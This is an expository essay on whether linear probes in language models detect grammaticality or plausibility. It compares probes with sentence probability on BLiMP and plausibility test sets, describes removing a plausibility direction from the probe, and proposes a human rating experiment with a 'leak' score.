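The probe's advantage is largest for single sentences, where nothing cancels out the effect of the message. It is smaller for pairs, and it disappears in some areas of grammar. With all six models, probability did better than the probe on BLiMP pairs that test ellipsis (leaving out repeated words) and on pairs such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself".

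The Dutch results are mixed in the same way. With the smallest model, the probe was right on 69% of pairs and probability on 75%. Probability also did better on Dutch pairs with the three larger models, although the gap shrank to 84% for the probe against 86% for probability with Gemma-2-9B. On single Dutch sentences, the probe did better with all four models, but only by 0.59 to 0.58 with the smallest. In Chinese, the probe did better on pairs as well, so probability doesn't always have the advantage on pairs.

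### How the probe did on plausibility

The probe did substantially worse than probability on Kauf and colleagues' plausibility sets, reversing the earlier order. A low score is desirable here because it suggests that the probe is not just detecting strange sentences.

Wang and colleagues plot these scores without listing them, and scoring below probability is an easier standard for the probe to meet than scoring no better than chance. The test may also have been too lenient. Kauf and colleagues' largest set has 391 pairs, including 134 in which both sentences are plausible, such as a cheerleader kissing a quarterback and the reverse. Wang and colleagues give the set's size as 1,564 sentences, which matches all 391 pairs counted in both active and passive form. If they did include the 134 pairs, even a perfect detector of plausibility would have scored only about 83% on the set, because it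 would have had to guess on a third of it. Probability was tested on the same pairs, however, so the probe's lower score is still some evidence that it is less sensitive to plausibility.

*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* used a wider control, with 26 sets of sentences that differed in plausibility, truth, how easy they were to picture and similar properties. The researchers counted a probe as successful if it beat probes trained on shuffled labels by at least five percentage points. Grammar probes succeeded in 55.9% of tests on grammar but only 11.2% of tests on the other properties. The overlap was small but real, and most of it came from a few of the sets.

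They then tried to remove the overlap. Let θ be the direction their grammar probe uses, from the average ungrammatical sentence to the average grammatical one, and φ the direction from implausible to plausible sentences, or the equivalent for another of the properties. Subtracting the part of θ that points along φ leaves

θ′ = θ − [(θ · φ) ÷ (φ · φ)] φ

For example, if θ is (4, 1) and φ is (0, 2), θ′ is (4, 0), which has no component along φ. Without the φ component, the probes detected grammaticality about as well as before, except in some of the smaller models. Removing the average direction of other grammar probes instead reduced their accuracy to chance. The original probes evidently responded somewhat to plausibility but didn't need it to detect grammaticality.

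### Where human judgements come back in

Wang and colleagues trained their probe without human judgements but evaluated it against the labels in BLiMP and CoLA. Those labels conflict with the plausibility control. On BLiMP, a grammar measure scores better if it rejects "The eye visited Irene", where an inanimate subject is paired with a verb that needs an animate one. "The laptop bought the teacher" has the same defect but is labelled grammatical in the control, so a measure that rejects it appears to track plausibility. A measure that treats these selectional restrictions consistently must score worse on one test or the other. Before combining the tests, researchers would have to decide whether the restrictions are part of grammar and remove the items whose labels conflict with that decision.

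The training data also mix grammar with meaning. "They allowed to be credible" no longer names the country it was about, and a random word like "fringe" makes a sentence senseless as well as ungrammatical. The probe could therefore have learned to detect whether a sentence has a coherent meaning. Sentences like "The boy tutored the nanny" can't rule this out, because their meaning is unlikely but coherent.

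Agreement errors offer a better test because they leave the message intact. The probes were right 88% to 97% of the time on BLiMP pairs that differ in whether the verb agrees with its subject, and 90% to 99% of the time on pairs like "this mouse" and "this mice". A probe that detected only missing messages could not have done this well. The training procedure was not designed to create agreement errors, though a random deletion or insertion could produce one by accident.

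### Putting human ratings through the control

Researchers could give people the same test by telling them to ignore meaning and rate the grammar of both sentences in each plausibility pair. They could then count how often the plausible sentence got the higher rating.

Averaged ratings would probably fail this check. In Juzek and Häussler's 2019 experiment, people who had been told to ignore meaning still rated the grammar of contradictory sentences 0.81 points lower. Kauf, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic inputs must be syntactically parsable to fully engage the language network*, made nonsense from ordinary sentences by replacing their nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with words of the same grammatical type. People rated the results less meaningful, as intended, but also less grammatical. The researchers had checked by hand that each verb still fit the structure around it,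 so mismatched verbs are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Counting how often the plausible sentence is rated higher would be a poor way to score people, however, because averaging makes even a small penalty look decisive. Suppose implausibility lowers every rating by 0.81 points, and ratings of the same sentence have a standard deviation of 1.5. With one rating per sentence, the plausible sentence gets the higher rating about 65% of the time. With the same penalty but an average of 25 ratings per sentence, it scores higher about 97% of the time.

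A fairer score would compare the penalty for implausibility with the penalty for a grammatical error:

leak = (plausible − implausible, both grammatical) ÷ (correct − incorrect, both plausible)

A pure measure of grammar has a leak of 0, and one that penalises implausibility and ungrammaticality equally has a leak of 1. The units cancel, so researchers could compare people with models. The leak in people's ratings was about 0.26 for the 2019 contradictions. For "cold laptops" against "water cold", it was above 1 in all eight models that Leivada and colleagues tested. The sentences and errors were different, so finding out how much purer human ratings are would require testing people and models on the same sentences.

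The material for such a study largely exists. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* supplies SCaMP, which already varies both grammar and plausibility. But its implausible sentences all break selectional restrictions, so a critic could say that people were right to mark them down. The 129 pairs like the one about the nanny would be safer, with an agreement error added to make four versions:

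- The nanny is tutoring the boy.
- The boy is tutoring the nanny.
- The nanny are tutoring the boy.
- The boy are tutoring the nanny.

A separate group would have to rate plausibility, with instructions that leave grammar out. *Cloze, Frequency, Surprisal, or Plausibility?*, a 2026 study that collected separate ratings of acceptability and plausibility, has suitable wording. Its instructions to 111 students defined a completely plausible sentence as one that "seems sensible and likely in terms of its content". The 60 fillers included 20 about unusual but possible situations, which gave people a reason to use the middle of the scale.

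With 25 grammar ratings for each version, the experiment would need 12,900 ratings, or 258 people rating 50 sentences each. That would be enough to detect an average penalty of a tenth of a point if ratings varied as much as in the example above and the penalty were similar across pairs. Comparing these ratings with those from a second group of the same size, who aren't told to ignore meaning, would show whether that instruction reduces the penalty.
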